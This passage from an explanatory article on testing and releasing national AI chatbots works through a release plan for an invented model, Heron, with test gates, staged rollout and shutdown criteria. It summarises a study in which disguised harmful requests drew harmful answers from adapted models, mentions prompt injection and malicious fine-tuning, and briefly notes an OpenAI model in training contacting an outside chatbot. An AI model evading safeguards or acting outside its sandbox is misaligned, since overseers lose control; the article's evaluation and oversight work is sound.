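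The direct cost of a delay is modest. Renting the 512 chips in the July plan for an extra month would cost about 3.4 billion won ($2.5 million) at the price the ministry gave for the contest's chips. If a million people each asked five questions a day, and one answer in 10,000 contained a severe error, there would be 500 severe errors a day. If a month of further testing halved that rate, it would prevent about 7,500 severe errors in the first month after launch, at about $340 each in chip rental. With so many users, even a small improvement can justify a short delay. However, the numbers of users and errors are invented, and the calculation leaves out the people who would have claimed a benefit sooner without the delay.

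Bae gave another reason for caution in July, when he said that South Korea must offer something better than the foreign services people already pay for if it wants them to switch. Someone who tries AI for All in December and gets a wrong answer about a pension can go straight back to ChatGPT, and may not return when the service improves.

The companies could also have tested more without moving the date. About 1,200 people who applied in the summer to judge the contest did not get a place on the citizen panel. If the ministry had invited them to try the chatbots in the autumn and each had asked 20 questions, the three companies would have had 24,000 answers to check before opening the services to everyone.

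## A release plan worked through for one national model

Neither South Korea nor Ukraine appears to have published the test scores its national service must reach before public release. A sponsor setting such pass marks first has to decide what to test. Sponsors usually claim that a national model knows the country better than foreign models do, and users assume that it is safe. A comparison of ten models found reasons to test both beliefs.

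### What to test

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and eight models they classed as national or regional alternatives. Most of the eight came from companies, but public sponsors make similar claims for their models. The team collected 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, mainly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams, and ran each model five times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the five languages other than English.

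| Language | Local or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Thai | Typhoon | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| Norwegian | AI Sweden's Nordic model | 61.4 | 95.1 | 62.4 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. Typhoon and the Nordic model are versions of Llama 3 that their developers trained further on local text, yet neither scored higher than Llama 3. The Nordic model was at a disadvantage because a Swedish institute built it and the test questions were in Norwegian. HyperClovaX did far better in Korean than every model except GPT-4o, which shows that local training can help.

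Fifteen native speakers also rated answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. For cultural fit on questions about life in Norway, GPT-4o averaged 5.0 and the Nordic model 1.8. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3. Each language had so few raters that small differences in these scores mean little.

For the safety test, the team took ten harmful requests and disguised each in 75 ways. Llama 3 gave a harmful answer to 15.6 percent of the 750 prompts, Typhoon to 34.0 percent and the Nordic model to 70.8 percent. The Nordic model also answered five of the ten requests when the team asked them without any disguise. Further training had apparently weakened the safeguards that came with Llama 3. But local adaptation can't explain every poor result, because a small general model from the French company Mistral had the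 highest rate of harmful answers, 73.6 percent.

Chae and colleagues conclude that national models don't always serve their intended users well and that their developers can neglect safety. The models date from about 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison with Llama 3 is still a good test to copy. A sponsor that adapts an open-weight model should check that the new version has gained local knowledge and kept its safeguards.

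### Official guidance on testing and retirement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should show that a system can fail safely, have people who did not build it help assess it, and then decide whether to deploy it. In a later supplement on generative AI, NIST recommends minimum thresholds for the go/no-go decision and specific criteria for switching a system off. It also advises operators to plan how they will tell users why a system has been shut down, what to use instead and whom to contact.

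The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025) tells departments to test a product fully before deployment, make sure they can reverse any update, and know how to close a system securely at the end of its life. For security, it advises them to avoid public chatbots on government websites unless they accept the risk of prompt injection, in which a user's message overrides the operator's instructions.

Australia's technical standard has the most detail on retirement. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires agencies, before retiring a system, to assess who depends on it, tell those people the schedule and the reasons, and give them information about alternatives. The standard is weaker on rollback. *Statement 36* recommends but does not require that agencies be able to return automatically to the last stable version after a critical failure that they have defined beforehand. Those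 priorities seem the wrong way round for a chatbot, which may need a rollback in its first week and retirement only years later.

Like the US federal rules on high-impact AI, this guidance leaves the numbers to whoever runs the system.

### Six gates for an invented model

The plan below is for Heron, an invented model in an invented country of five million people, with one main language and two minority languages. The national language institute, a public body, made Heron by adapting an open-weight model into an instruct model with 8 billion parameters. The institute will host a free chat service that helps with writing, answers questions about the country and explains public rules with links to official pages. It wants to publish the weights later.

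Before testing, the institute publishes its definition of a severe error, with examples such as a wrong appeal deadline, a dangerous dose of medicine or a statement that an illegal act is legal. Testers use the finished service, with its prompt, documents and filters.

| Gate | Measure | Pass mark | Sample | Who signs | Cases behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic facts and arithmetic | Facts that every resident knows; school arithmetic | No wrong facts; 180 sums right | 50 facts, each asked three times; 200 sums | The institute's head of testing | CKIP-Llama-2-7b, Lucie |
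| 2. National and legal questions | National knowledge, compared with the original open-weight model; complete answers about legal rules | 20 more right answers than the original model; 380 legal answers that are complete or refer the user to an official page, with at most 80 referrals | 400 national questions; 400 legal questions | A senior lawyer at the justice ministry | MyCity, GOV.UK Chat |
| 3. Severe errors | Answers to ordinary questions from the public | At most one severe error | 4,750 different questions | The head of the national advice service | MyCity |
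| 4. Minority languages | Severe errors and clear writing, as judged by native speakers | No severe errors; 270 clear answers | 300 questions in each language | The minority-language council | Apertus |
| 5. Red-teaming | Harmful answers to plain and disguised requests | None to plain requests; at most 5 percent to disguised ones, and no more than the original model gives | 100 plain requests; 2,000 disguised ones; 20 testers for two days | The national cybersecurity agency | Lucie |
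| 6. Switching off | Time from the report of a fault to its removal | Every time limit met | Three unannounced rehearsals | The institute's internal auditor | Phoenix |

After all six people or bodies have signed, the institute's director decides whether to release the model. The director may hold back a model that passed, but may not release one that failed. Only the institute's board can change a pass mark, and it has to publish the change before the next test. The minister announces nothing until the director has signed.

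#### How the tests work

People outside the project write the 50 basic facts, which include the national day, the head of state and who made Heron. On the arithmetic test, a model that normally gets 85 percent of sums right would score at least 180 out of 200 only about 3 percent of the time. If Heron fails this test, the institute could still offer it as a writing tool that declines sums, and test whether it does.

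The second gate tests whether Heron is worth having. If it answers questions about the country no better than the free model it was built from, the institute has little reason to launch it. If the two models are equally good, and one is right and the other wrong on 90 of the 400 questions, Heron would finish at least 20 ahead by luck about 2 percent of the time. The legal questions describe people just inside and just outside each limit. The cap on referrals prevents Heron from passing by sending everybody to the official page.

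For severe errors, the institute takes questions at random from helpline records and website searches, after removing personal details. By the detection formula used for canary releases, 2,995 answers with no severe error would rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, but that rule also stops some good models. Allowing one error makes the test fairer but requires more answers. If a model makes severe errors at a rate *p*, the expected number in *n* answers is λ = *np*, and the chance of at most one is approximately

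e^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 answers, the expected number of failures in 4,750 answers (λ) is 4.75, and the model has a 5 percent chance of passing. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 would pass 92 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under the stricter rule. Grading the extra 1,755 answers takes about 88 hours, at three minutes each.

Graders also make mistakes, so the institute mixes in 100 answers that contain planted severe errors. If the graders catch only 80, they are probably missing a fifth of the real ones too, and the test rules out a rate of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. Graders should also work blind where possible. The UK Government reports that in early tests of GOV.UK Chat, specialists rated answers without knowing which ones a person had written, and the team then measured how closely the specialists agreed.

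In each minority language, 300 answers without a severe error rule out a severe-error rate above about 1 in 100, which is ten times the limit for the main language. Heron therefore starts with writing help and general questions in those languages. It answers legal questions in them only after native speakers have graded 3,000 legal answers. If Heron fails in one language, it replies in that language with a helpline number, and the rest of the launch goes ahead.

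For red-teaming, NIST distinguishes ordinary users, subject experts, mixed groups and people working with an AI system. Heron's 20 testers include a pharmacist, a debt adviser, speakers of both minority languages and several people who enjoy finding ways to make systems fail. Software then sends Heron 100 harmful requests, each worded plainly and in 20 disguised versions. This tests Heron more broadly than ten requests with 75 disguised versions each, because a model that refuses one request in many disguises may still answer a different one. The cybersecurity agency can refuse to sign if any answer gives real help with a weapon, whatever the percentages.

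For the last gate, the auditor calls the duty officer to report an invented fault, once during working hours, once at night and once on a weekend. The auditor times the response from the start of the call, because deciding to stop a model can take much longer than stopping it, as it did when an OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot. The auditor also checks that someone answers the helpline and that a correction reaches a set of test accounts.

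### From 500 users to the public

A model with a severe error in 1 of 2,000 answers would pass the third gate about 31 percent of the time. If 500 invited users then asked ten questions each, they would see about 2.5 severe errors on average, with a 92 percent chance of at least one. If the institute instead opened the service to 500,000 people immediately, they would see about 2,500. The institute therefore widens access in four steps. The table assumes that each person asks ten questions during a step.

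| Step | Users | Severe errors at a rate of 1 in 2,000 | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation, four weeks | 500 | 2.5 | At most one severe error in all 5,000 answers |
| Lottery, eight weeks | 10,000 | 50 | At most one in a random sample of 4,800 |
| Open to all without publicity, eight weeks | Perhaps 50,000 | 250 | At most one in a random sample of 4,800 |
| Public announcement | Perhaps 500,000 | 2,500 | Weekly checks continue |

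Specialists can grade all 5,000 answers from the invited users in about 250 hours. Heron has only a 9 percent chance of passing both the third gate and this first step if its true rate is 1 in 2,000, and an 83 percent chance if the rate is 1 in 10,000. These probabilities hold only if the invited users ask much the same questions as the helpline callers did.

The institute recruits the 500 through libraries, advice centres, schools and minority-language groups, and asks 50 of them to provoke bad answers. Because this group doesn't represent the public, anyone can apply for the second step, and the institute chooses among the applicants by lot. People who apply are probably keener on AI than everyone else, so the third step may still produce unexpected results.

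If the institute changes the model during any step, Heron returns to the first gate. After a change to the prompt or filters, testers rerun the tests on the 50 facts, the legal questions and the harmful requests. The legal questions alone take a specialist about 20 hours, so in an emergency the institute blocks the topic instead of editing the prompt.

### When to withdraw Heron

Every week, specialists grade 600 randomly chosen answers. They also check faults that users, charities or officials report. The institute publishes the following criteria before the first invited user logs in.

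| | Block a topic | Return to the old version | Close the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A specialist confirms a severe error, and it recurs in at least 3 of 20 rewordings of the question | Two severe errors in a week's sample, or three topics blocked in a week | Five severe errors in a week's sample, a leak of users' conversations, a credible report that an answer led to serious injury, or a fault that the old version shares |
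| Time limit | 30 minutes | Two hours | 15 minutes |
| Who decides | The duty officer | The service manager, or the duty officer if the manager doesn't answer within 15 minutes | The duty officer |
| Fallback for users | The official page and helpline for that topic | The last version that passed a step | A search page for official guidance, and helplines with extra staff |
| Notice to people misled | A correction in the conversation, and an email to those who left an address | The same, with an entry in the public change log | The same, with a notice on the home page and a statement to the press |
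| Conditions for return | 300 new questions on the topic without a severe error, and a specialist's signature | All six gates | A published post-mortem, all six gates, and a fresh start with 500 users |

A specialist has four hours to check a reported error. If none is available, the duty officer blocks the topic until one is. The 20 rewordings separate recurring faults from isolated ones. A fault that appears in 30 percent of answers to a question would trigger the block 96 percent of the time, and one that appears in 1 percent would trigger it about once in 1,000 times. The institute corrects isolated errors and contacts the people who received them, but it does not block the topic, because doing so after every error would soon block every topic on a busy service.

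The weekly sample is good at detecting a sudden decline. If the rate of severe errors rose to 1 in 100, the first week's sample would have a 98 percent chance of containing at least two. At 1 in 10,000, a false alarm would occur about once in 11 years. But at 1 in 2,000, the chance of an alarm in a given week is only about 4 percent, so the institute also adds up the results every eight weeks and applies the limit of one severe error in 4,800 answers. If Heron exceeds that limit, the service manager has two hours to restore the old version.

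The duty officer can close Heron without approval, but only the director can reopen it. A mistaken closure leaves users with a search page for a few hours, whereas waiting for a senior official could expose thousands of people to a bad answer. During the first step there is no old version to restore, so the institute closes the service, which the 500 users can manage without. In later steps, staff test the old version on the questions the new one failed before restoring it, in case it has the same fault.

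Suppose Heron gives a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, 30 days instead of the 14 the law allows. A housing charity reports it at two o'clock. By three a specialist has confirmed the mistake and reproduced it in 7 of 20 rewordings of the question, and the duty officer blocks questions about eviction. Staff search the stored conversations and find 46 people who received the same advice, 31 of whom left an email address. Those 31 get a correction that afternoon, with the telephone number of a free legal service. The institute can't extend a court deadline, so it also warns advice centres to look out for the other 15.

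#### Closing it for good

Even if nothing goes wrong, Heron will eventually be retired because its funding ends or a better model replaces it. The institute gives six months' notice, asks which schools and offices have built services on Heron, and lets users download their conversations. NIST also points out that some users may have become emotionally attached to a system.

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41*, Australian agencies must keep the records needed for a later audit and must securely wipe or reuse the machines. Heron's staff copy the test results, signed decisions, change log and final weights to the national archive before erasing the servers. They keep stored conversations only as long as the privacy notice allows, which should be long enough to contact anyone affected by a recent mistake.

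### Why the weights come last

The institute can reverse every step so far, but it can't recall published weights. It therefore waits until Heron has served the whole public for three months, then makes a separate go/no-go decision on publishing the weights.

Testers repeat their tests on the bare model, because anyone who downloads it can discard the prompt, the documents and the filters. Lu and colleagues list malicious fine-tuning among the risks of open models, so a team of outside specialists spends two weeks trying to retrain Heron to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The institute may publish the weights if the retrained model gives no more help than open-weight models already available. The cybersecurity agency and the director both sign off on the release, and the institute publishes the test results a month before the weights to give outsiders time to object.

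While the weights are withheld, researchers can't check them for faults that nobody would notice through a chat page, and companies that want to build on Heron lose most of a year. The institute could lend the weights to ten research groups during the lottery step, under a written agreement. But one of the groups might leak a copy, so the retraining test would have to come first.

### Whether developers could game the thresholds

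Nobody has shown that 1 in 1,000 is the right limit for severe errors. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST says that consistent practices for evaluating AI are "only beginning to emerge". A sponsor can still base its limit on how many severe errors its staff can handle. If Heron answers 20,000 questions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 20 severe errors, and staff have to find and contact each person affected. If they can handle only five a day, the institute needs a limit of 1 in 4,000, and establishing that Heron meets it takes about 12,000 answers without a severe error. The institute could also keep the original limit and admit only enough users to ask 5,000 questions a day.

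How much harm is acceptable is a political choice, and this reasoning doesn't settle it. Publishing the limit early at least lets people argue about it before the institute has a result to defend.

The more serious problem is that developers can game the tests by training a model on the questions, as some people suspected in the Korean contest. This does little harm for the 50 basic facts, such as the date of the national day, because everyone wants Heron to know them. For the other gates, an outside body such as the national exam board should write the questions, keep them secret and replace them after each attempt. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, although it begins with image analysis (Bordoloi, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, 2026). It has also drafted a method for organisations to design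 their own tests instead of relying on general ones (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

Even when the questions are secret, a team can keep trying until it gets lucky. A model with a severe error in 1 of 1,000 answers has a 5 percent chance of passing the third gate on each attempt, and a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts if the team doesn't improve it. The institute should therefore publish every attempt, including failures. From the third attempt onwards, it could require 6,640 answers with at most one severe error, which would cut this model's chance of passing to 1 percent per attempt.

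Developers may also argue that an error wasn't severe. The head of the advice service decides these disputes using the published examples and records the reasons.

### Whether a small team could afford it

Most of the measurable cost is specialists' time.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Legal questions, severe errors and minority languages | 288 |
| All answers from the 500 invited users | 250 |
| Samples from the next two steps | 480 |
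| Red-teaming by 20 people | 320 |
| Total | 1,338 |

At an assumed €60 an hour, this comes to about €80,000, or 1.5 percent of what Portugal spent on developing Amália. Writing the questions and repeating failed tests could easily double the cost. That would still be a small part of a national model's budget, though finding specialists who have the time may be harder than paying them.

Keeping someone on duty costs more. A week has 168 hours, so at 35 hours each the institute needs nearly five duty officers, before allowing for holidays. A small team could rely on staff at a government data centre that already runs around the clock, provided those staff have the criteria and the authority to switch Heron off. Otherwise, the chat page could open only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays, which takes about two people. Users would lose access in the evenings and at weekends, but someone would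 always be available to stop bad advice while the page was open.

#### A smaller plan for a research demonstration

A university laboratory showing an experimental model for a month can manage with a much smaller release plan if it limits what the model does. The demonstration page offers only the tasks the researchers want to study, such as summarising or rewriting text, and the model declines questions about health, law, tax and benefits. The page also states the model's known weaknesses in plain words.

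Two people outside the project write 30 basic questions, and the model must answer or properly decline each one twice. If the laboratory advertises the model for arithmetic, it must also get eight out of ten sums right. Staff from another group grade 300 answers, none of which may contain a severe error, and five outsiders spend an afternoon trying to make the model misbehave. The checks take about one working week of people's time. The head of department then signs the decision, names one person who can close the page, and admits 100 invited users during office hours. The page closes automatically after 30 days unless the head signs again.

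This gives much weaker protection than the full plan. With 300 clean answers, the rate of severe errors could still be 1 in 100, so 100 people asking ten questions each might see ten such errors. The risk is tolerable because the page does not answer questions on the most dangerous subjects and every user has agreed to take part in a test. The laboratory still has to compare the bare model with the model it was built from before publishing any weights, since a small team can't recall them either.

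The demonstration page does not display the government crest, and no minister announces it. If a ministry wants to promote the model, the laboratory takes the page down and begins putting the model through the six release gates.
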